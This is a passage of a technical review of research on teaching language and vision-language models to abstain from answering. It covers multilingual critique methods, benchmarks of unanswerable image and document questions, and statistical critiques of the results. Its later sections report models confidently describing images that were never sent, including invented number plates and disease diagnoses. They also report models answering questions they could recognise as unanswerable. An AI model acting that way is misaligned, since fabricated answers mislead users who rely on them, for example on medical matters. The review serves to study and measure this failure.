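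Chen and colleagues attribute the Chinese result to the training texts, in which officials at the imperial court often open with a formula such as "This foolish minister does not know" and then give a detailed answer. On their account, the model reproduced the formula when a question resembled those texts, and had no such pattern to follow for questions about the internet or Bitcoin. The evidence for this explanation is limited. The Chinese figures come from seven checkpoints of a single training run, which aren't independent, and Chen and colleagues call the difference suggestive. The Japanese test used only ten questions. The method also counted keywords, so it missed doubt expressed in other words.

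Later training can teach a model to use such phrases when it is actually uncertain, as R-Tuning does in English. The study doesn't test whether English abstention training would override an existing habit in another language, but it shows why counting hedges is a poor way to compare languages. A scorer that treated the minister's formula as abstention would rate the Classical Chinese model as most cautious on the questions it knew best.

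## Using feedback in several languages to decide when to abstain

A developer who can't retrain a model or read its activations can still ask it to check its own answers. Feng and colleagues have the model write three critiques of its answer, each in a language related to the user's, and then use them to decide whether to withhold it. With GPT-4 and exam questions in seven low-resource languages, this gave an abstain accuracy of 0.678, about six points above the best existing method. The critiques help a model find its wrong answers but also lead it to withhold many right ones. There is little evidence for Feng and colleagues' suggestion that shared culture explains the gain.

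The method works by prompting at answer time and changes no weights, so it doesn't test whether trained abstention transfers, even though the paper's title refers to teaching models to abstain. Every question in the main tests has a right answer among its options, so the tests cover knowledge gaps but not missing evidence or false premises.

### From an answer to a verdict

The model first answers the question. The system then asks it to write a paragraph reviewing whether that answer is correct, in a language named in the prompt, and repeats the request for two more languages. Finally, the model gets the question, its answer and all three critiques, and must label the answer true or false. If the label is "false", the system withholds the answer.

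In one example, the model was asked in Chinese what provides most of our information about the Earth's core, mantle and lower crust. It chose samples from deep drilling, but the right answer is the speed and path of seismic waves. It then wrote critiques in three languages. In Arabic it supported drilling, in Slovak it wrote confusedly about nuclear energy and gravity, and in Danish it wrote that scientists usually measure the magnetic field and the temperature and humidity of the surface. The model judged its answer false, and the system withheld it.

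That was the right decision, but none of the critiques gave the right reason for it. The model may have treated their disagreement as a sign of error. In another Chinese example, the model answered that delegates to American party conventions have little interest in politics. The Danish critique gave good evidence against this answer, which was that delegates often know more about politics than most people.

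### Which languages to use

Feng and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the languages of the three critiques. All three can be in the question's language, in English, in languages picked at random, or in the languages most closely related to the question's.

They measured relatedness with Lang2vec, a database that describes each language by lists of numbers for six attributes, including grammar, geography and language family. If *v*ₐ(ℓ) is the list for language ℓ and attribute *a*, the printed distance between two languages is

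dist(ℓ, ℓ′) = (1/6) Σₐ *v*ₐ(ℓ) · *v*ₐ(ℓ′) / (‖*v*ₐ(ℓ)‖ ‖*v*ₐ(ℓ′)‖).

This is an average cosine similarity, so more similar languages score higher. The paper then selects the three languages with the lowest scores, which would be the least related ones.

The formula is almost certainly a misprint, because the published lists of languages are mostly sensible. Bengali gets Hindi, Telugu and Nepali, and German gets Dutch, English and French. When the researchers chose by language family alone, Spanish got Catalan, Romanian and French. When they deliberately chose the most distant languages, ChatGPT's abstain accuracy in low-resource languages fell from 0.443 to 0.418.

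Some choices of feedback language are still odd. Chinese gets feedback in Arabic, Slovak and Danish, while Slovak gets it in Chinese, Arabic and Danish rather than in Ukrainian, a close relative. When the researchers chose by speech sounds alone, Danish, Slovak, Ukrainian and Tamil all got feedback in Chinese, Italian and Dutch. Such different languages probably share a list because the database has gaps.

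The table shows average abstain accuracy in the seven low-resource languages.

| Language of the critiques | GPT-4, MMLU | GPT-4, HellaSwag | Aya-13B, MMLU | Aya-13B, HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question's own | 0.613 | 0.478 | 0.551 | 0.501 |
| English | 0.617 | 0.421 | 0.599 | 0.527 |
| Three at random | 0.631 | 0.457 | 0.583 | 0.551 |
| Three related | 0.678 | 0.592 | 0.635 | 0.577 |

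The paper's reported gain of up to 9.2% is relative. It corresponds to 5.7 percentage points for related critiques with GPT-4 on MMLU, over the best existing method, which reuses a decision made in English and averaged 0.621. On HellaSwag, related critiques beat the same method by only 1.6 points. In high-resource languages on MMLU, they did not improve on English critiques, scoring 0.785 compared with 0.789.

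The benefit of using feedback in several languages depends on which languages are chosen. With GPT-4, feedback in random languages did slightly better than feedback in the question's own language on MMLU and slightly worse on HellaSwag. Related languages beat random ones in all four columns of results, by between 2.6 and 13.5 points.

These averages are less certain than they look. Feng and colleagues describe test sets of about 800 questions per language, but most of GPT-4's MMLU scores are consistent with much smaller sets, such as 145 questions in Bengali and 129 in Telugu. Their table of repeated runs gives the same totals. If the sets were that small, GPT-4 answered fewer than 1,000 MMLU questions across the seven languages, the 4.7-point lead of feedback in related languages over feedback in random ones is only about twice its standard error, and a lead in any single language is very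 weak evidence.

The number of critiques also matters. With random languages, Aya-13B scored 0.496 on MMLU with two critiques, 0.583 with three and 0.500 with four. Feng and colleagues conclude that performance levels off at three. But nothing in the method explains why a fourth critique would lower the score by about eight points, so a lucky choice of three may have inflated some of the main results.

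### What the critiques contribute

Critiques in different languages seem to help because their content differs. ChatGPT's abstain accuracy in low-resource languages was 0.443 when it wrote separate critiques, but 0.373 when Feng and colleagues gave it one set of feedback translated into several related languages.

Feng and colleagues also translated the critiques into English and had GPT-4 classify each set of three as similar, complementary, conflicting or unrelated. Sets in one language were classified as similar about three and a half times as often as sets in several languages. Related languages produced the most conflicting sets, and abstain accuracy was highest on conflicting sets. Feng and colleagues conclude that conflicting critiques help the model reflect on its answer.

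But conflicting critiques may only be a sign that the model can't answer the question. If its critiques disagree mostly when it is guessing, withholding the answer will usually be right, whatever the critiques contain. A developer could test this by skipping the final verdict and withholding every answer with conflicting critiques. If that worked as well as using the verdict, the model wouldn't need to weigh the arguments.

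### How many answers get through

Feng and colleagues don't report coverage beside abstain accuracy, but two of their other measures for Aya-13B on MMLU imply it. One is *r*, the share of right answers among those the model gives. The other, effective reliability, is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the number of questions. With coverage *C*,

effective reliability = *C*(2*r* − 1).

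For related languages, *r* is 0.447 and effective reliability is −0.029, so *C* is about 0.27. The next table gives the results for the low-resource languages. These results are approximate because they come from averages over seven languages.

| Language of the critiques | Coverage | Right answers among those given |
|---|---|---|
| The question's own | 40% | 39.7% |
| English | 31% | 38.8% |
| Three at random | 24% | 36.4% |
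| Three related | 27% | 44.7% |

Without critiques, about 34% of Aya-13B's answers were right. Critiques in random languages led the model to withhold three quarters of its answers, but barely raised the share of right answers among the rest. Critiques in related languages raised that share 11 points above the original 34%, while the model withheld a similar proportion of answers. This gain is better evidence for choosing related languages than abstain accuracy is, because a general tendency to withhold answers can't produce it.

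However, related critiques also lead Aya-13B to withhold most of its correct answers. It would answer about 34 of 100 questions correctly if it never abstained, but it gives only about 12 of those correct answers and withholds the other 22, along with most of the wrong ones. More than half of the answers it gives are still wrong. A system that withheld every answer would have an abstain accuracy of about 0.66, higher than the 0.635 of the best method in the study.

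### Fairness between languages

Feng and colleagues also measured how evenly each method serves speakers of different languages, using the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. With *n* languages and their scores *u*₁ to *u*ₙ in ascending order,

*G* = (1/*n*) [*n* + 1 − 2 Σᵢ (*n* + 1 − *i*)*u*ᵢ / Σᵢ *u*ᵢ].

If all languages score the same, *G* is zero. For two languages with scores of 0.5 and 0.7, it is about 0.083.

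Related critiques had the lowest coefficient, 0.028, compared with 0.032 for the most even existing method, which uses the model's output probabilities. English critiques had the highest, 0.056. English critiques averaged 0.604 when languages were weighted by number of speakers but 0.565 when they were weighted equally, so they worked better for widely spoken languages than for those with fewer speakers.

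A low Gini coefficient shows only that scores are similar across languages. With related critiques, Aya-13B's abstain accuracy on MMLU was 0.631 in high-resource languages and 0.635 in low-resource ones, but the model answers about 41% of the questions correctly in the first group and 34% in the second. Speakers of a low-resource language such as Telugu can therefore get fewer useful answers even when abstain accuracy is equal.

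### Is it culture?

In a further test with ChatGPT, Feng and colleagues chose feedback languages from the same cultural cluster in the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. In low-resource languages, abstain accuracy rose from 0.443 with the default lists to 0.532, and the Gini coefficient fell from 0.094 to 0.044. They conclude that feedback from related cultures helps most.

The cultural setting may do better partly because it picks some languages with more training data. By default, a Tamil question gets critiques in Malayalam, Marathi and Kannada, all low-resource languages. The cultural setting replaces them with Arabic, Hindi and Bengali. Arabic and Hindi have far more text in the training data, so ChatGPT probably writes better critiques in them. Arabic also isn't an obvious cultural neighbour of Tamil. The second-best setting, which chose languages by their speech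 sounds, gave Tamil questions critiques in Chinese, Italian and Dutch and averaged 0.502 across the low-resource languages.

The amount of training text can't fully explain the results either, because the most distant languages did worse than the default ones. A fairer test of culture would compare languages the model writes equally well, some from the same culture as the question and some from other cultures.

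### A second model as critic

If the model writes poor critiques in Telugu or Kannada, another model can write them. Feng and colleagues had GPT-4 answer MMLU questions and used Aya-13B, a weaker but more multilingual model, to write the critiques. Abstain accuracy in the low-resource languages rose from 0.678 to 0.715. Most of the gain came from Telugu (0.636 to 0.735) and Tamil (0.659 to 0.722), while accuracy in Marathi fell very slightly.

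Replacing GPT-4's own critiques with Aya-13B's lowered abstain accuracy on average in high-resource languages. In German, for example, it fell from 0.852 to 0.788. The exception was Vietnamese, where GPT-4's critiques had worked worst of the eight languages and Aya-13B's raised accuracy from 0.555 to 0.668. This suggests that a critic's skill in the relevant languages can matter more than its general ability. Some of the gain could also come from the two models making different mistakes.

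### Voting on each critique separately

A bad critique can lead a model to withhold a right answer or give a wrong one. *CausalAbstain* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) aims to prevent this by using critiques only when they change the verdict enough. This method also relies only on prompting.

The model first judges its answer true or false three times without any critique. It then writes three critiques in each chosen language and gives a separate verdict for each critique. The method borrows two quantities from the theory of causation. The natural direct effect (NDE) is the effect of the proposed answer on the verdict without critiques, and the total indirect effect (TIE) is the effect that passes through the critiques in language *i*:

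NDE = JSD(*D*(*Q*, *A*), *D*₀)

TIEᵢ = JSD(*D*(*Q*, *A*, *F*ᵢ), *D*(*Q*, *A*)).

*Q* is the question, *A* the proposed answer and *F*ᵢ the critiques. *D* is the distribution of the verdicts and *D*₀ is a fair coin. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they are identical. To turn three verdicts into a probability, Sun and colleagues take the shares of "true" and "false" verdicts, *t* and *f*, and compute

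P(true) = e*ᵗ* / (e*ᵗ* + e*ᶠ*).

Two "true" verdicts out of three give a probability of 0.583, and three give 0.731.

If the direct effect is at least as large as the indirect effect in every language, the system follows the majority of the verdicts without critiques. Otherwise it follows the majority of all the verdicts with critiques (nine votes for three languages).

One example uses critiques only in Chinese. The question is to find the smallest possible *b* for a complex number *z* = *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are positive whole numbers and *z*³ + *z*² + *z* is real. The model answered 6, but the right answer is 11. Without critiques, its verdicts were true, false and true, so P(true) was 0.583 and the NDE was 0.0034. The first critique rejected the answer and correctly derived 11. The second also rejected it, but gave *b* as 1. The third confirmed 6. With two of three verdicts now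 "false", P(true) fell to 0.417 and the TIE was 0.0137. Because the TIE was larger than the NDE, the system followed the critiques and withheld the answer.

With three verdicts at a time, however, the comparison can never change the outcome. If most verdicts without critiques are "true" and most with critiques are "false", the two probabilities lie on opposite sides of 0.5, so the distance between them is always greater than the distance from the first one to 0.5. The indirect effect is therefore larger, and the system follows the verdicts with critiques. If the two majorities agree, it makes no difference which one the system follows. So the rule always gives the majority of the verdicts with critiques, and the same holds with several languages.

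Sun and colleagues report that always following the critiques lowers average abstain accuracy by 0.6 to 2.3 points compared with their full method. Under the rule printed in the paper, the two versions should agree on every question, so the difference must come from something else, such as new samples or code that departs from the paper. The real difference between their method and Feng and colleagues' is that in theirs the model writes nine critiques, judges each separately and decides by majority vote.

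That change seems worthwhile. The table gives abstain accuracy in four low-resource languages (Bengali, Telugu, Nepali and Kannada), with the best of four older methods for comparison.

| Model and test | Best older method | Feng and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MMLU | 0.606 | 0.660 | 0.687 |
| GPT-4o, HellaSwag | 0.589 | 0.692 | 0.716 |
| ChatGPT, MMLU | 0.596 | 0.471 | 0.555 |
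| ChatGPT, HellaSwag | 0.603 | 0.503 | 0.534 |
| Aya-13B, MMLU | 0.524 | 0.561 | 0.561 |
| Aya-13B, HellaSwag | 0.503 | 0.556 | 0.632 |

Voting did better than a single verdict in five of the six comparisons and equalled it in the other. But asking ChatGPT to state its confidence beat both methods. Critiques seem to help only when the model can write useful ones in the languages used.

The same study retested the single-verdict method on two other models, using MMLU questions in eight languages, including Chinese and Kannada. On Llama 3.2 it scored 0.479, the lowest of seven methods. On Phi-4 it scored 0.514, behind the much simpler method of asking the model to judge its own answer (0.531). Voting scored highest on both models, with 0.565 on Llama 3.2 and 0.547 on Phi-4. So the advantage that Feng and colleagues found doesn't hold for every model, although with only a few hundred questions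 per language, the differences could be due to chance.

The choice of languages mattered here too. On HellaSwag, feedback in random languages scored two to four points below feedback in related ones with all three main models. But Sun and colleagues had used 100 extra questions to pick the best list of related languages for each question language, which gave the related languages an advantage. With ChatGPT, critiques in English alone did as well as critiques in several languages (0.588 and 0.583).

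### Answering the question again in other languages

A system can also ask the same question in several languages and check whether the answers agree. *MKA* (Duwal, 2025) tested this on multiple-choice MMLU questions in Bengali, English, Swahili, Yoruba, Japanese and Indonesian.

A translation model, NLLB-200, puts the question and its options into six other languages. The tested model answers each version, and NLLB-200 translates the six answers back. The system then picks the answer whose wording is on average most similar to the others, and computes its confidence from how close the other five are in meaning:

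*c* = (1/5) Σᵢ *w*ᵢ cos(*e*ₛ, *e*ᵢ).

Here *e*ₛ and *e*ᵢ are embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of the selected answer and of answer *i*. The weight *w*ᵢ is 1.5 if the similarity exceeds 0.8 and 1 otherwise, so close matches count more. If *c* is below a cutoff, the system withholds the answer.

Suppose two of the other five answers match the selected one exactly and three have a similarity of 0.2. The confidence is (2 × 1.5 + 3 × 0.2)/5 = 0.72, which is above the cutoff of 0.64 for Gemma 2 27B, an open model, so the user gets the answer. If only one matched and the other four had a similarity of 0.2, the confidence would be 0.46, and the system would withhold the answer.

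Duwal reports large gains in some languages. The scores below are for the best model and the best group of translation languages. The baseline is the best model's accuracy when it answers every question in the original language.

| Language | Baseline | With the pipeline | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 0.245 | 0.420 | +71.2% |
| Indonesian | 0.435 | 0.528 | +21.4% |
| Swahili | 0.285 | 0.342 | +20.1% |
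| English | 0.620 | 0.716 | +15.5% |
| Japanese | 0.515 | 0.455 | −11.6% |
| Yoruba | 0.390 | 0.294 | −24.6% |

The score used with the pipeline is abstain accuracy multiplied by coverage. Duwal multiplies by coverage so that a model can't do well by withholding nearly everything. That aim is reasonable, but the product can score perfect abstention no higher than answering everything. A model that gets 30 of 100 questions right scores 0.30 × 1 = 0.30 if it answers everything, and 1 × 0.30 = 0.30 if it withholds exactly the 70 wrong answers. If it withholds only 35 of the wrong answers, it scores 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.42, more than it would for perfect abstention. When accuracy is below one third, withholding a few answers at random also raises the score.

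The measure limits how much abstention can raise a score. A model with answer accuracy *a* can score at most ((1 + *a*)/2)², so to score 0.42, the pipeline must have answered at least about 30% of the Bengali questions correctly. The best baseline answered 24.5% correctly, so some of the gain comes from better answers and not from abstention.

The Bengali baseline is also suspiciously low. Guessing among four options would get 25% right, and all five models scored below that, one at only 5.5%. Duwal counts an answer as right when its embedding is close enough to that of the correct option, so the scorer may have marked correct answers wrong because they were in an unexpected form. Each language had only 200 questions, and Duwal chose the cutoffs on the same runs that produced the scores. These results don't show how well agreement between languages separates right answers from wrong ones.

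Duwal suggests that poor translation explains the loss in Yoruba. On a standard measure of translation quality, NLLB-200 scores 13.8 from English into Yoruba, compared with 37.9 into Swahili. If that is right, agreement between languages is least useful in the languages where models know least, because translation systems tend to be weak in the same languages.

### Costs and shared errors

All these checks multiply the computation needed for an answer. Feng and colleagues' method calls the model five times per question. Sun and colleagues count ten calls for theirs, one for the answer and nine for critiques. That count appears to omit the three verdicts made without critiques, which a developer could drop because they don't affect the outcome. Duwal's method needs six answers, plus a translation in each direction for each answer.

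More calls also make the decision more random. When Feng and colleagues sampled the critiques three times for the same MMLU questions, the decision stayed the same for 71% of the questions in Bengali and 84% in Tamil, with four other languages in between. For the other 16% to 29%, whether a user gets an answer depends on which critiques the model happens to write. The average scores hardly change between runs, so they don't reveal this variation.

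A deeper limitation is that one model writes all the critiques or all the answers, so it can repeat a mistake in every language. Disagreement between languages is useful evidence that the model doesn't know something, but agreement is much weaker evidence that it does. Suppose the owner of the dog on prednisone again asks for a dose without giving the dog's weight. If the model assumes 20 kilograms, it may well make the same assumption in Hindi, Nepali and Kannada. Agreement between the answers would then count as high confidence, although they all rest on an invented weight. The model can also learn a false belief from English text and repeat it in every language.

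A critic from a different developer, such as Aya-13B critiquing GPT-4, should share fewer errors with the model it critiques, though models trained on similar web text will still share some. A developer also has to compare critiques with methods that need fewer model calls. Letting a model reason in English, for example, takes one call and improved uncertainty estimates in low-resource languages. A fair comparison would give both methods the same number of calls and include unanswerable questions as well as questions the model lacks the knowledge to answer.

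The models in all three studies date from 2024 or earlier. A current model that writes fluent Telugu may gain less from critiques in related languages, because its Telugu critiques would already be good. None of the three studies trains a model on multilingual critiques. A developer could run the critiques once over a large set of questions and fine-tune the model to reach the same decisions without them, which would remove the extra calls. Training on some languages and testing on others would show whether the abstention carries over to new languages.

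## What models that abstain on text do with unanswerable image questions

With a plain prompt, leading 2025 models answered nearly every unanswerable image question in one large test, and in another they usually described pictures that nobody had sent. A warning in the prompt made them abstain far more often, so they had at least part of the ability. A vision-language model contains an ordinary language model, so it could inherit a habit of abstaining that the language model learned from text. The evidence on such transfer is indirect, because none of the main studies trained a model to abstain on text and then tested it on images.

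### How a vision-language model works

The image encoder cuts a picture into small squares and turns each one into a list of numbers. A connector, usually a small network, converts these lists into the form in which the language model represents words. In the simplest design the connector is a single matrix *W*. If the encoder produces the lists *z*₁ to *z*ₙ, the language model receives

*Wz*₁, *Wz*₂, …, *Wz*ₙ, then the words of the question,

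and writes its answer one word at a time, as it does with text. When the dog owner attaches a photograph, the language model gets hundreds of these converted lists along with her question about the dose.

Developers usually start from a finished language model and join it to an image encoder through further training on pictures paired with instructions and the desired responses. *TUBench* (2024), a benchmark of unanswerable image questions, calls this visual instruction tuning.

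Abstention could carry over from text to images because the reason for abstaining is often the same. A photograph of a brown dog beside a pill bottle provides about as much information for answering the owner's question as a sentence describing the scene. If the connector converts the picture into a form close enough to words, the language model can detect that the dog's weight is missing, as it would in text.

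Abstention trained on text could also fail to carry over to images, for two reasons. First, *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) suggests that standard training overwhelmingly rewards answering, which biases the model towards answering even when its activations show that the evidence is insufficient. Second, a question's wording often suggests a good guess. Most bananas are yellow, so a model can name a banana's colour without using the picture. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that image training encourages this shortcut, because a right answer earns the same reward whether or not the model used the picture.

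Even without training a model, an experimenter could ask it each question twice, once with the picture and once with a written description of the picture. If the model abstained only when given the description, the problem would lie in how it handles pictures.

### Questions about a missing picture

The simplest unanswerable image question is one with no image attached. Suppose a user asks what breed the dog in her photo is, but the upload fails. The model receives only text, so if it names a breed, poor vision can't be the cause.

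OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card (2025) includes a test in which OpenAI removed the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. Asadi and colleagues ran a broader, independent test. They wrote 200 questions, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", across 20 categories and sent them without images or further instructions to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

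A model failed if it described visual details without expressing doubt or acknowledging that it had no image. On average, the models failed more than 60% of the time. When the prompt also included the kind of instructions testers commonly add, most models failed on 90% to 100% of the questions.

The invented details were specific, such as number plates and expiry dates. Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, without supplying any images. It often reported a normal result or gave no diagnosis, but overall it more often diagnosed a disease, such as a heart attack or melanoma.

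These results are evidence against transfer, because a model needs only its text skills to notice that a picture is missing. But the study doesn't show how the same models respond when a user asks about "the passage above" and there is no passage. It also doesn't test the underlying language models before image training. If a language model asked for the missing X-ray before that training but described it afterwards, the training would have removed the earlier behavior.

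Asadi and colleagues also ran six standard benchmarks without the images, and the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. That ratio exaggerates the problem, since random guessing would get about half of the yes-or-no questions in one of the benchmarks right. But GPT-5.1 did better than chance without the images on MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions with four options each. It answered 76% correctly with the images and 48% without them, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

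The researchers then trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the images. On held-out questions, it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Questions like these reward a vision-language model for answers it can produce without using the image, so training on them could well weaken abstention.

Telling a model that the image is missing changes its behaviour. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it did worse in 23 of 30 MMMU-Pro subjects, and better in five, than when they simply left the image out. They infer that the model works in two modes, a cautious one when it has been told the image is missing and another in which it behaves as if it had the image. That is plausible, but asking a model to guess may also make it reason less carefully.

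A developer can check for this failure by running each question with and without the image. If the answer doesn't change, the image may not have influenced it. *Mirage Probes* (2026) uses this comparison to label a model's answers, then tests whether a probe can recover the label from the activations. The comparison isn't conclusive, because a model that uses a photo of a yellow banana will give the same answer as one that guesses the color.

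### Three kinds of unsolvable question

Most unanswerable image questions come with a picture. In *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) took multiple-choice questions about images from the MMBench benchmark, removed those that GPT-4 could answer from the text alone, and made the rest unsolvable in three ways.

The right option was deleted from 820 questions, so a model asked to count three cows has to choose between two, four and eight. Another 919 were given options from a different question, so the model might have to choose between colours. The remaining 356 were given a different picture, which may show no cows at all.

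A model earns credit only if it answers the original question correctly and declines the unsolvable version. A model that always answers or always declines therefore scores zero. The table gives early scores, as percentages, for models given no hint that a question might be unsolvable. The first column is accuracy on the original questions from the set with deleted options.

| Model | Original questions | Right option deleted | Irrelevant options | Wrong picture |
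|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 86.0 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 84.4 | 11.5 | 19.7 | 37.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 76.7 | 17.8 | 27.0 | 33.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 84.3 | 50.5 | 48.9 | 55.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 88.7 | 32.2 | 46.1 | 71.1 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 45.6 | 56.1 | 65.2 |

Accuracy on ordinary questions is a poor predictor of abstention here. LLaVA-OneVision-7B beat GPT-4o on the original questions but almost never declined an unsolvable one. Miyai and colleagues attribute commercial models' lead over most open ones partly to refusal training. If that is right, the commercial scores can't be used to test transfer from text.

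Miyai and colleagues note that the larger LLaVA-NeXT model learned from the same image questions as the smaller one. The larger model scored two to three times as high when the right option was missing. It has a much larger language model, so the language model seems to affect how well a model handles such questions.

LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B were both built from the same language model, Qwen2-7B, but when questions came with the wrong picture, LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored 2.5 and Qwen2-VL-7B scored 37.1. This gap suggests that abstention doesn't automatically carry over from the language model. The two differ in both image encoder and training, but poor vision is unlikely to explain LLaVA-OneVision-7B's low score, because it did slightly better than Qwen2-VL-7B on ordinary questions. Apparently, what developers do when they add images can preserve or suppress abstention.

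He and Chen found a weakness in the benchmark. They trained a probe on a model's activations for the questions and options, without the pictures, and the probe distinguished solvable items from unsolvable ones with 90% accuracy. Some unsolvable items are unavoidably recognisable from the text alone, since a list of colours doesn't answer a question about how many cows there are. But the result means a model can decline many of these questions without using the picture.

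### Is the language model or the vision at fault?

Miyai and colleagues came closest to comparing the same question in text and image form. They wrote the answer into the prompt, for example that there are three cows, and asked the model to choose between two, four, eight and "None of the above". The model no longer has to count the cows, so if it still picks a number, it has a problem with language. If it fails only when it has to get the count from the picture, the problem is probably with vision.

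GPT-4o succeeded in most skill categories, and InternVL2, an open model, did fairly well. For these two, the researchers conclude that the main obstacle is understanding the image. LLaVA-NeXT-13B, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL did very badly even when given the answer.

Better image encoders alone would not be enough for those three models. Image training had already altered their language models, so the result doesn't show that they had failed to learn abstention from text. Giving the same written questions to the original Qwen2-7B would show whether it could choose "None of the above" before developers added images. The test also covers only questions with deleted options and gives the model an explicit way to decline.

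The researchers then tried two remedies that work through language: having the model reason step by step and having it review its own answer. For LLaVA-OneVision-7B, step-by-step reasoning raised the score from 4.5 to 37.9 when the right option was missing, but only from 2.5 to 14.9 when the picture was wrong. This suggests that the model's weakness is mainly in language, though it also has some trouble comparing the question with the picture.

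Reviewing its answers mostly made GPT-4o more cautious. When the correct option was deleted, reviewing raised the share of unsolvable questions it declined from 52.3% to 75.1%, but lowered its accuracy on the original questions from 80.2% to 69.8%. When the question came with the wrong picture, GPT-4o already declined 90.2% before reviewing, so there was little to gain. In that test, reviewing lowered its accuracy on the originals by 12 points and its combined score from 65.2 to 57.9.

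### Abstention in newer models

Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tested newer models on more realistic damage. Their benchmark, MM-AQA, has 2,079 questions, 942 of them unanswerable. Each of its two parts alters answerable questions along a different axis.

The first part contains 553 science and engineering questions from MMMU, the benchmark MMMU-Pro is based on, and is organized by how much each question depends on its picture. If the picture is essential, the researchers crop, mask, blur or darken it. Otherwise, they rewrite the question. The second part contains 1,526 questions about long documents and is organized by whether the remaining evidence is enough to answer the question. Here the researchers hide pages, corrupt numbers, add contradictory notes or shift the question to a year the document doesn't cover. There are 22 kinds of alteration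 in all.

Two vision-language models then classified each altered question as answerable or unanswerable. If both classified it as unanswerable, it entered the benchmark, and if they disagreed, people decided. Human annotators checked a sample of the accepted questions and confirmed that 98% were unanswerable.

The researchers tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, each alone and in two multi-agent systems. In both systems, one copy of the model proposes an answer and a second copy approves it or replaces it with "I don't know". One system does this once, and the other allows up to three rounds of revision. The table gives the percentage of unanswerable science questions on which each setup abstained, then the percentage for answerable ones, calculated from the published totals.

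| System | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, plain prompt | 1 / 0 | 5 / 1 | 4 / 1 |
| One model, warned about wrong answers | 42 / 5 | 37 / 11 | 18 / 2 |
| With a checker, one pass | 83 / 50 | 62 / 22 | 56 / 29 |
| With a checker, up to three rounds | 78 / 49 | 46 / 12 | 70 / 37 |

With a plain prompt, the models almost never abstained. Adding a warning that spelled out consequences for wrong answers made Sonnet abstain on 42% of the unanswerable questions but only 5% of the answerable ones. General caution would have raised both rates together, so the model must have had some information about which questions were unanswerable that it did not use with the plain prompt.

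The way the benchmark was made points to the same conclusion. Two models judged whether the questions were answerable, and both came from the same families as the models tested, which Madhusudhan and colleagues list as a limitation. The judging models identified the questions as unanswerable, but the tested models nearly always answered them when simply asked to answer.

On the document questions, Sonnet abstained on 17.0% of the unanswerable items with a plain prompt and 71.2% with the warning. GPT-5's rate rose from 2.0% to 53.5%, and Qwen's from 3.6% to 37.9%. With a checker and a single pass, the plain-prompt rates were 85.2% for Sonnet, 69.4% for GPT-5 and 64.4% for Qwen.

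On the science questions, adding a checker cut Sonnet's share of right answers to answerable questions from 60.7% to 38.2%. It also cut the share of wrong answers from about 39% to 12%, so more than half of the withheld answers would probably have been wrong. Madhusudhan and colleagues count every withheld answer against the system, although abstaining is the right response when the model doesn't know the answer. More rounds of checking didn't help consistently.

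Park and colleagues measured self-knowledge with the statistic *d*′. By this measure, Sonnet separated the two kinds of science question better alone with the warning (about 1.5) than with a checker and a plain prompt (about 1.0). GPT-5 did better with the checker and plain prompt (about 1.1) than alone with the warning (about 0.9). A checker therefore makes a system much more willing to abstain, but doesn't reliably improve its judgement about when to abstain.

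Madhusudhan and colleagues score each system with a variant of the Matthews correlation coefficient, on which 1 is perfect. Sonnet on its own did best, averaging 0.344 over the two parts, compared with an estimated 0.83 for human experts. The formula gives random abstention about −0.2 on the science questions, not the 0 the researchers list, because it also penalises wrong answers to answerable questions. Qwen's score of −0.005 with a checker is therefore better than chance.

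A simple change to the prompt worked well on the science questions. When the researchers told Sonnet to work out what evidence was present and what was missing before deciding whether to answer, it abstained on 62.8% of the unanswerable questions, and its accuracy on the answerable ones was no lower than with a plain prompt. On documents, the same instruction raised abstention to 82.8% but cut right answers from 67.3% to 46.4%.

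A cutoff on stated confidence didn't carry over between the two parts either. On a scale from 1 to 5, the best rule for Sonnet was to withhold only answers with confidence 1 on the science questions, but all answers below 5 on the documents. A cutoff tuned on one kind of image would be badly wrong for the other, much as happens between languages.

### Absent, damaged and contradictory evidence

Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that models abstain when evidence is missing but try to interpret it when it is damaged or contradictory. They base this on a breakdown by type of alteration that covers only Sonnet, run with the warning and step-by-step reasoning.

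| Alteration | Questions | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Science: question rewritten to ask for something unavailable | 65 | 78.5% |
| Science: wording made ambiguous or contradictory | 48 | 45.8% |
| Science: picture blurred, darkened or barred | 60 | 43.3% |
| Science: picture cropped or masked | 80 | 26.2% |
| Documents: evidence removed | 354 | 86.4% |
| Documents: numbers or tables corrupted | 196 | 71.4% |
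| Documents: question moved beyond what the document covers | 54 | 64.8% |
| Documents: contradictory note added | 85 | 37.6% |

The document results support the conclusion. Sonnet usually abstains when half of the relevant pages are hidden, which leaves an obvious gap, but it usually answers when every page is present and a note contradicts them. The low abstention rate for contradictory notes may overstate the failure, though. The original pages are still intact, so a careful reader might trust them over a note of unknown origin and mention the conflict. The scorer looks for set abstention phrases, so it could count such a reply as a failure.

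The claim about absent evidence is much weaker for pictures. Sonnet abstained least often when images were cropped or masked, even though these changes remove the most information and one of the masks covers at least 70% of the image. The researchers explain that the model tries to work with what is left because parts of the picture remain and the question still reads normally. MM-AQA has no science questions with the picture removed entirely. Asadi and colleagues tested that case on several models, including Sonnet 4.5, and found that they usually responded with confident descriptions.

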